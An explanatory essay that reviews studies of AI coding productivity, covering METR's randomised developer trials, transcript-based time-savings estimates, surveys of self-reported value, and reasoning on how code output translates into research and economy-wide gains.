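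Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. In studies that count lines of code or finished changes, wordier code or one job split into three can look like higher productivity. METR avoided this by measuring how long developers took to complete tasks they had defined before the coin flip.

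Developers who could use AI were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they actively spent on each task, including any corrections after another developer reviewed the work.

By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other tasks. The researchers adjusted for this with a regression:

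$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,AI_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of that time without AI, and $AI_i$ equals 1 if the developer could use AI. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so access to AI multiplies the time by $e^\beta$. The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.174, and $e^{0.174}$ is 1.19, so tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. Without the adjustment, the difference would have been 34 per cent.

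The result held up in several checks. Self-reported times could be inaccurate, but the screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the self-reports for the same tasks (25 and 24 per cent). The researchers labelled 54 recordings of tasks that developers were supposed to do without AI, and found that they had used it in only three. About 12 per cent of tasks had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so the researchers had to estimate how long corrections would take. Under extreme assumptions about that time, the slowdown was still between 14 and 23 per cent.

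The developers were slower with AI partly because they were already very good at the work. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and one said that an AI agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. Another, who had never worked with a particular feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved three hours. The best customer-support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study also gained little from an AI assistant.

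The AI was also unreliable by current standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and often spent time reviewing and testing code that they then threw away. One lost at least an hour this way before solving the problem by hand. The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.

Those models are now far out of date. The slowdown was measured in early 2025, and even then Becker and colleagues did not claim that it applied to most developers. They thought AI might help considerably on new projects or unfamiliar code.

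### How fast developers thought they were

The developers misjudged their speed by more than a small slowdown would suggest. The table converts the main forecasts and results into the time a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
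| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers hardly changed their minds after doing the work. They thought AI had shortened the tasks by a fifth, but even at the most favourable end of the interval, it had slightly lengthened them. In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) calls "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. It also expects the misjudgement to apply in more settings than the 19 per cent figure does.

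The misjudgement may also help to explain the slowdown. The developers could choose whether to use AI, so anyone who knew exactly when it helped would have used it only then, and should have finished at least as quickly as without it. The developers must therefore have used AI on some tasks where it slowed them down, whether through misjudgement or for another reason. Even very experienced programmers seem to have had trouble choosing suitable tasks for an assistant.

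Another reason could be that work feels faster when it feels easier. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial. Some developers said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI, but the researchers found no clear sign that this caused the slowdown.

Developers were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They could also roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, although their estimates of the savings were too high overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they predicted the largest savings, of at least about a third, and the slowdown grew as their predictions became less optimistic.

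Surveys rely on similar estimates, so if the same pattern holds elsewhere, they may correctly identify the kinds of work that benefit most while exaggerating the benefit. Correcting every survey by the gap in this trial would be a mistake, however, because the gap could be quite different for other people and newer tools.

### Whether the developers lacked skill

Critics of the trial often object that its participants did not know how to use the tool, Cursor. While 93 per cent had used AI models before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, only 44 per cent had used Cursor. METR trained them in a half-hour call, which also covered the trial's procedures. Developers passed once they could ask Cursor's agent to change a file, accept the change and undo it. Passing showed that they knew the controls, but not that they could choose suitable tasks or write good instructions. They also received occasional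 tips during the trial, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files.

Becker and colleagues looked for signs that inexperience had caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI also made little difference. If developers had just needed a few days to get used to the tool, the slowdown should have been smaller among previous users and on later tasks.

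The researchers then grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, before and during the trial. There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience, and that person took roughly 25 per cent less time with AI. Critics could reasonably see this as a sign that developers benefit from the tool after long practice.

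After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. With both developers in the group, the estimated time saving falls from about 25 per cent to about zero.

Becker and colleagues reply that the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers themselves do, and that they found no evidence of below-average skill. They also say that much more experience could plausibly produce a speedup. The trial is good evidence that a competent, fairly ordinary user of early-2025 tools could be slower with them on a familiar project, but it provides very little evidence about expert users.

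#### Why a few tasks per person are not enough

The developers completed an average of 15 tasks each, and none completed more than 28. Programming tasks vary so much that these are too few to measure one person's gain. The published interval implies that a typical task took either about 1.85 times as long as the regression predicted or about 54% as long.

Suppose AI makes no difference to a developer's speed, and she completes 15 tasks, about half of them with AI. If her tasks are as unpredictable as the average, her estimated time with AI could easily be anywhere from about half to nearly twice her time without it. Even with 28 tasks, the estimate could range from 37 per cent less time to 58 per cent more. Chance alone could therefore easily produce a 25 per cent saving for one developer and a slowdown for another.

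By the same rough calculation, METR would need about 240 tasks from one person to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true saving of 20 per cent. That is nearly as many as all 16 developers completed in total.

More tasks would not settle whether practice caused the saving, either. Two developers with long experience of Cursor also differ in their projects, their knowledge of the code and the tasks they choose. Someone who has long relied on AI may also have become slower at working without it, and the comparison would then show a saving even if she were no faster than before she started using AI. To test the objection properly, researchers would need many highly experienced users willing to do half their work without AI, and by the end of 2025 such people had become hard to find.

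### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Many open-source developers had by then started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

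| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up: returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up: new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are consistent with no effect, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A real difference would be slightly surprising, because the first trial suggested that AI would help more on smaller and newer projects.

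The change since the first trial is more convincing. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that a swing from 19 per cent more time to 18 per cent less would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not, and the two trials included different tasks. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this view mainly on conversations with them, and calls the trial's own data very weak evidence about how much more they gained.

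#### Refusals and withheld tasks

METR still randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task, but the trial included only tasks submitted by developers who had agreed to take part.

Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers did not want to. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. A participant in the first trial had already said they would be unlikely to join another for this reason. The developers who refuse are those who expect to lose most by giving up AI, so the average gain measured among those who remain will probably be lower than the average for developers as a whole.

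Developers who did join could still keep using AI on the tasks where they most wanted it, by not submitting those tasks. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers told METR they had done this. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40, saving 27 per cent of her time overall. If she withholds those four from the trial, it will find a saving of only 5 per cent. That figure is correct for the six tasks she submitted, but it understates the saving across all her work. Random assignment can't correct the error, because only the submitted tasks are randomly assigned.

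#### Lower pay, unfinished tasks and parallel agents

METR had also cut pay from 150 US dollars an hour to 50. A developer who dislikes working without AI might do it for 150 dollars but not for 50, so the cut probably drove away more of the keenest users. METR thinks the main cause of the missing people and tasks was that developers had come to expect more from AI. That seems plausible given what developers told interviewers, but pay fell just as the tools improved, so the data cannot separate the two causes.

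After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest without AI, unaided work looks faster than it is. Adjusting for forecast times helps only if the developers knew in advance which tasks would be hard.

Agents also made it difficult to record how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something unrelated for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. She has worked on the task for 25 minutes, but 75 minutes have passed. Reporting 75 minutes would overstate the time the task took, because she got other work done while the agent ran, but reporting 25 could understate it, because that leaves out any time she lost by switching between tasks.

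Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Others had begun to take on tasks that suited AI better, so the time saved may not reflect the value gained.

#### Whether the true gain was larger

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers, because refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks all bias the estimates downward. But the argument has a gap. The developers who refused to take part expected large gains, and METR's first trial had shown that developers can expect large gains without getting any.

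Developers in the first trial could at least predict which tasks AI would help with more than others, and an independent reanalysis suggests the same was true in the follow-up. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average gain, but the developers' opinions are a poor guide to how much. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

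The missing participants matter even more for estimates of how unevenly AI benefits its users. The most active users of AI probably include many of the most skilled. A trial without them would underestimate how much more the best users gain than everyone else, even if its estimate of the average gain were nearly right.

### Estimating a separate gain for each developer

A blogger who writes as TFD used METR's published data to study differences among the developers who did take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced the time for a task by 6 per cent overall.

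TFD first divided the tasks by how much time the developers expected AI to save. AI saved 12 per cent of the time on tasks for which they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. This supports the idea that withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. But the real difference could be smaller, because TFD tried different cutoffs, deliberately chose one that produced a large difference, and gives no confidence intervals.

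To compare developers, TFD used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how fast each person generally works relative to their forecasts and how much AI changes their speed. The model assumes that the individual gains form a bell curve around the average gain, and estimates the width of that curve from everyone's data. Calculating each person's figures separately would produce erratic estimates for anyone with only a few tasks.

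The model then pulls each person's result towards the average, moving noisier results further. Suppose the average saving is 7 per cent and two developers each appear to save 30 per cent, one over 40 tasks and the other over four. The model might keep half of the first developer's lead over the average and a tenth of the second's, making their estimated savings 18.5 and 9.3 per cent. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, makes sense because an extreme result from four tasks is much more likely to be luck than one from 40.

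In TFD's model, the average saving was 7 per cent and the largest for any developer was 25 per cent. The 25 per cent figure already includes shrinkage, so it is more credible than the highest raw result would be, but it depends on how well the model estimated the width of the bell curve. If the estimate was too wide, the model would shrink the results too little, and 25 per cent would be too high. However, shrunken estimates are usually less spread out than people's true gains, so some participants may have saved more than 25 per cent without completing enough tasks to show it.

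The model also can't show why one developer gained more than another. A developer with a high estimated gain might be skilled with agents, have a project that suits agents, or be unusually slow without them.

#### A rough allowance for the missing tasks

TFD also estimates how large the saving might have been without the selection effects. The calculation assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. The savings for the two groups of tasks differ by 7 percentage points. Adding half of that, 3.5 points, to the overall saving of 6 per cent gives 9.5 per cent, and adding it to the top developer's 25 per cent gives 28.5 per cent. These average 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that TFD reports from unrounded figures.

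TFD presents this as an exercise that leans towards high savings, not as a best guess. Treating every missing developer as equal to the best of those who stayed is generous, but the result could still be too low if the missing tasks were unlike anything in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90 per cent of the time, and a few such tasks could change a developer's total considerably. No reanalysis can settle this, because the trial has no times for tasks that nobody submitted.

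### Other ways to run the experiment

METR proposed six ways to continue the research. They differ mainly in whether anyone has to work without AI and, if nobody does, in what replaces the comparison between working with and without it.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Little time to see how people's habits change |
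| The same set task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | The task may not resemble people's own work |
| Each person uses AI for all tasks or for none | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and less precise results |
| Records of ordinary work | Includes the keenest users | No record of the same work without AI |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value | People misjudge their gains |
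| Tests of agents working alone | Need no volunteers to give up AI | Leave out what the user contributes |

Assigning AI to people instead of tasks would require some developers to give up AI completely. It would also be less precise, because differences in people's ordinary speed would add noise to the comparison. In METR's trials, each developer worked both with and without AI, which removed much of that noise.

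METR has also tried some of the cheaper options. In February 2026, a week before it proposed these designs, it published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its staff's coding sessions. That May, it published a survey of 349 technical workers about the value of their work.

Company records can cover far more people than a trial can. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software produced. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent on corrections after a review, but not the time their reviewers spent. A developer could therefore appear faster in that trial partly because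 a colleague was doing more of the work.

#### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a newer pilot trial in which everyone could use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

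This design avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Participants don't have to give up AI, so keen users have less reason to refuse to take part, and no one can hold back a task. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer how to treat the hours when an agent works alone.

But the 1.8 figure is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it can't be compared with the results of METR's earlier trials, which measured AI against no AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, the total gain from Fable 5 would be more than 1.8 times. The task may also suit agents unusually well, since an agent can time the script after each change to see whether it runs faster. Many tasks in a mature open-source project have no such measure, so the developer has to judge whether the result is good enough.

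## Seven engineers at one organisation: why large time savings are not equal productivity gains

Records of ordinary work include the keen users who refused to join METR's trials with software developers, but they contain no comparable work done without AI. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026), Amy Deng of METR tried to fill this gap by having a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The analysis covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The seven seem to have done this work between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI, but Deng thinks their real productivity gains were substantially lower.

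### Estimating the two times

The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time spent with it, so someone who does six hours' worth of work in two has a factor of 3. Deng calculated one for each person on each day.

Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents in it. If an agent worked alone for an hour while its user was in a meeting, that hour added nothing, which seems fair. But an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing also added nothing, which makes the factor too high. Reading can take a long time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

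To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, Deng first used GPT-4o to summarise what the agent did in each long transcript, keeping the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. Deng told it to count no time for failed requests, abandoned ideas, setting up agents, or trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed. Counting those bug fixes would have made an agent that introduced bugs seem to save more time than one that wrote correct code the first time.

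#### Checking the AI judge

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the finished code and the problem descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This is accurate enough to distinguish a person with a factor of 1 from a person with a factor of 10, but not a factor of 4 from a factor of 6.

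A high correlation can also hide a consistent error, because a judge that doubled every human estimate would still have a correlation of 1. In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could miss that one session had undone the work of another.

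On a few working days, Deng also asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was lower than the speedup calculated from that person's transcripts. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their gains, so if these staff did the same, the true figures are lower still.

### Running several agents at once

The staff with the highest factors tended to have more agents working at the same time. The table shows their averages for January. (The factors in it run from 2.1 to 11.6; the range of 1.5 to 13 allows for uncertainty.)

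| Staff member | Agents directed at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Staff member A organised his work around running agents in parallel. He wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the result, so an agent could sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more while he started others. He often had more than ten sessions open.

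Some of the link between parallel agents and time savings is arithmetic. Suppose two agents each do three hours' worth of work. If the user runs them one after the other and spends an hour directing each, the time savings factor is 3. If the user can direct both in the same hour, it is 6. That is a real gain as long as both tasks were worth doing and the user can still check the results.

However, data from seven people can't show that this way of working caused the difference. A was the only one who averaged more than 1.6 agents, and he also used Claude Code for far longer each day than anyone else. Across the seven, the factor correlates at 0.99 with the number of agents and at 0.97 with hours of use, so their effects can't be separated with this data. A may also have had more skill, a more suitable project or a greater willingness to accept code he had not read.

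The type of task could explain both the parallel agents and the savings. A large, well-specified job lets an agent work alone for two hours, which saves a lot of time and leaves the user free to start a second agent. Someone whose project needs a decision every five minutes can't save that much time or run a second agent, however skilled she is.

A better test would have the same people list their tasks in advance, then randomly limit them to one agent on some days. Parallel work doesn't always help, even when agents organise it themselves. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared 2,124 runs in which coding agents worked either with helper agents in parallel or in sequence. Allowing parallel work increased token use, but its effect on success varied between tools and tasks.

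### Why the factor is an upper limit

A's figures are hard to believe as a measure of productivity. Multiplying 11.3 hours a day by a factor of 11.6 gives about 130 hours of unassisted work a day. Over his 26 active days, that would be roughly 85 forty-hour weeks, or more than a year and a half of ordinary engineering in one month.

The time-savings factors overstate productivity gains partly because they compare specialists with a generic "experienced engineer". Suppose that, without AI, such an engineer would need six hours to change a database and the person who maintains it would need three. If she does it in one hour with AI, her time-savings factor is 6, although AI has made her only three times as fast.

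The transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, which AI does not speed up. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand and the meetings four, so she has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight:

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 4 \times 1}{8} = 2.5$$

Deng calls the factor a "soft" upper bound because people may also use AI outside Claude Code. If the researcher had spent two of her other four hours writing with a chatbot, at a factor of 10, she would have done 38 hours' worth of work in eight hours. Her overall factor would then be 4.75, higher than the one for coding. Deng thinks this is unlikely to be true of METR's staff.

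Even 2.5 may be too high, because it counts 16 hours' worth of coding that she would never have attempted in one day by hand. Suppose that before AI she also spent four hours coding and four in meetings. With AI, she could do the same work in one hour of coding and four of meetings. That is five hours instead of eight, so she is 1.6 times as fast.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why the two answers differ. Her gain is 1.6 on the tasks she did before she had AI, and 2.5 on the tasks she chooses now that coding takes less time. An employer usually cares about a third quantity, how much more valuable her total work has become.

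If task $j$ takes $t_j$ hours by hand and $t'_j$ hours with AI, and she does $x_j$ of them before AI and $x'_j$ afterwards, the three gains are:

$$\text{old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j x_j}{\sum_j t'_j x_j}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{u(x')}{u(x)}, \qquad \text{new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j x'_j}{\sum_j t'_j x'_j}$$

Here $u$ is the value of everything she does. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the gain in value lies between the other two. They assume that she divides her time to produce as much value as possible, and that doing twice as much of every task would double the value.

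With AI, she can repeat her old day's work in five hours and spend the other three on more of the same mix, so she can produce at least 1.6 times the old value. Before AI, she could have done 1/2.5 as much of each task in her new mix in eight hours. She preferred her old mix, so the old day must have been worth at least 1/2.5 of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 2.5 times the old one.

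#### Much faster, slightly more productive

The gap can be far wider when someone starts doing a new kind of task. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, and each hour of her usual analysis is worth one point. AI does not speed up that analysis, but a coding agent lets her build a set of dashboards in four hours instead of the 100 it would have taken by hand. The dashboards are worth six points in total, so she gives up four hours of analysis, worth four points, to make them.

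Her time savings factor on the dashboards is 25. Over the whole week, she has done 36 hours of analysis and 100 hours' worth of dashboards. That is 136 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a factor of 3.4. But the value of her week has risen only from 40 points to 42, or 5 per cent.

She has made a sensible choice, because she gave up four points to get six. But the time estimates alone are not enough to work out how much she gained. The transcript is consistent with the dashboards being worth anything between four points and 100. If they were worth less than four, she would not have built them with AI, and if they were worth more than 100, she would have built them by hand.

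The table compares this example with three in which a person always spends half the day on code and half on work that AI does not speed up, such as writing documents. In those three, value is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work, so a lot of one is worth little without the other. METR calculated the cases where coding becomes twice and five times as fast.

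| Example | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Coding four times as fast | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Coding five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |
| Analyst's dashboards | 1.0 | 1.05 | 3.4 |

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work like the dashboards, which people do only because AI has made it easy. *Formal Uplift* has two authors, one of whom began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, and he had built almost none, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

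Work that gets done only because AI makes it quick can still be valuable. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an engineer estimates that a human would have needed four years to make a set of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026. The fixes cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The four-year estimate is a poor measure of their value because nobody was going to spend that long on them, but a more reliable service could be worth a lot.

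The inequalities also depend on people knowing where AI helps. The developers in METR's first trial used it on tasks where it slowed them down, and others may use agents because they enjoy it or hope to learn something. If such mistakes are large enough, the gain on new tasks could be smaller than the gain on old ones.

#### How common substitution is

In Deng's comparison with human estimates, one staff member said 3.5 of eight code changes were work they would not have done without AI. These made up about 47 per cent of the time all eight would have taken by hand. If that work had no value, a factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. This is one person's judgement about eight changes, so it shows that the correction can be large but doesn't establish how large it should be for anyone else.

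*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) covers many more people, all employees of JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 58 per cent of their evaluations of coding agents, they mentioned work they would otherwise have skipped. Most respondents in technical roles also said that the past week's tasks had produced experiments and learning that had no tangible value yet.

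The researchers separately followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10 per cent more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

This does not mean that most of the tokens were wasted. Engineers also used agents for research, planning and data analysis, which need not end in a commit, and commits range from a corrected typo to a month's work. But it is a good reason not to follow the companies that have ranked engineers by how much they use agents.

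### Asking about value instead of speed

Time estimates cannot measure value, so METR asked people about both. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026) reports a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question.

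Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI in the same time. The first and third estimates should agree, since someone who would have taken twice as long would have produced half as much in the same time. They differed noticeably, so people clearly found at least one of the two questions hard to answer.

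The difference between speed and value is what we would expect if people had moved towards quicker, less valuable tasks. METR's researchers had expected an even larger difference. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

#### Who reported the largest gains

People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value. Skill that comes with practice could explain this, but so could selection or enthusiasm.

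METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group the researchers examined, although estimates based on transcripts had shown very large time savings for some of their colleagues. The employees may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate the benefit, which they knew about from the earlier trial. They may also have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less. METR's researchers weakly favour the first explanation.

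The researchers also looked closely at the seven respondents who put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work they could inspect, and both seemed to have overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that the researchers doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, but this looked more like a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

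The check was informal, and the researchers had reason to expect exaggeration. Still, if a tenfold gain in value were common among heavy users, we would expect the check to confirm it in at least one of the seven cases.

The medians may not represent technical workers in general either. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other participants came from its staff's professional networks.

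### More than a day's work in a day

Finished code is a stricter test than a transcript because someone has decided to keep it. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared project, and studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex.

Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each accepted change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread those hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2 per cent of contributors' working days had an estimated total of at least 24 hours of unassisted work, up from 2.0 per cent a year earlier.

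That first figure represents only about two days out of 101, so the exact size of the increase means little. The later quarters are more informative because each includes more than 500 working days. The share was 1.0 per cent at the end of 2025 and 5.1 per cent in early 2026.

The trend is also more reliable than the level, because the same models produced the estimates every quarter. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day's work estimated at 24 hours could easily be 15. Like Deng's factors, the figures are an upper limit on time saved.

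Even so, 75% of the days in the latest quarter came to less than 12 hours, well below the 130 hours a day implied by A's transcripts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI missed any work outside this one project, while Deng's method also counted plans, explanations and code that nobody kept. But they suggest that much of what an agent does in a busy session may never reach a finished product.

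### What eight times as much code implies

According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how large the gain might be, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026). He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

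$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. If $\beta$ is one half and $C$ rises eightfold while $N$ stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eight because more code is of limited use without more ideas to test.

This formula fixes how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa also tried one that lets this vary. The answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so to produce eight times as much code, AI would have to make coding far more than eight times as fast. That would have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend more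 of their time coding, so a smaller speedup would be enough. The two effects nearly cancel when the increase in code happens to be about eightfold.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 if the share is 30 per cent and 4.3 if it is 70 per cent. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says that a fuller analysis should vary the share.

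#### Wordier and less useful code

The calculation also assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. AI probably speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on critical code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, with a central figure of about 2.5.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a figure Kwa himself calls sketchy, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold and the estimated gain to about twofold.

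Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The simple formula would then give a gain of about 1.6. But Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only coding, which probably makes his estimate too low.

Uneven use could lower the estimate further. The eightfold figure is based on total code divided by the number of contributors, and Kwa notes that it does not describe the median person. Suppose that half the researchers produce 15 times as much code as before and the other half produce the same amount as before. The average is still eight times as much code, but the first group's output rises by a factor of 3.9 and the second group's does not change, so the average gain is a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.8.

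#### From researchers to the company

When each researcher becomes more productive, the company's research may not speed up by the same amount, because AI research also requires computing power. Under a formula Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold productivity gain per researcher would make Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has also found that code review has become a bottleneck as people produce more code.

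METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's pace more directly. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

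This is probably the more useful figure, because better models are much closer than lines of code to what Anthropic is trying to produce. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

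## From uneven individual gains to estimates for the whole economy

Few workers use AI as heavily as Anthropic's engineers, and many don't use it at all. An estimate for a whole economy has to include all of them. The basic sum multiplies the share of work each person does with AI by the gain on that work, then averages the result over everyone:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,g_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers, $s_i$ is the share of worker $i$'s hours that her AI-assisted tasks would take without AI, and $g_i$ is the fraction of that time AI saves. A worker who uses AI for a tenth of her work and saves a fifth of that time saves 2 per cent of her hours. When savings are this small, the percentage fall in hours nearly equals the percentage rise in output per hour.

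Researchers rarely know both numbers for the same people. More often, a survey measures how much people use AI, an experiment on other people measures the gain, and someone multiplies the two averages. Among people who use AI, the correct sum is

$$\overline{s\,g} = \bar{s}\,\bar{g} + \text{cov}(s,g)$$

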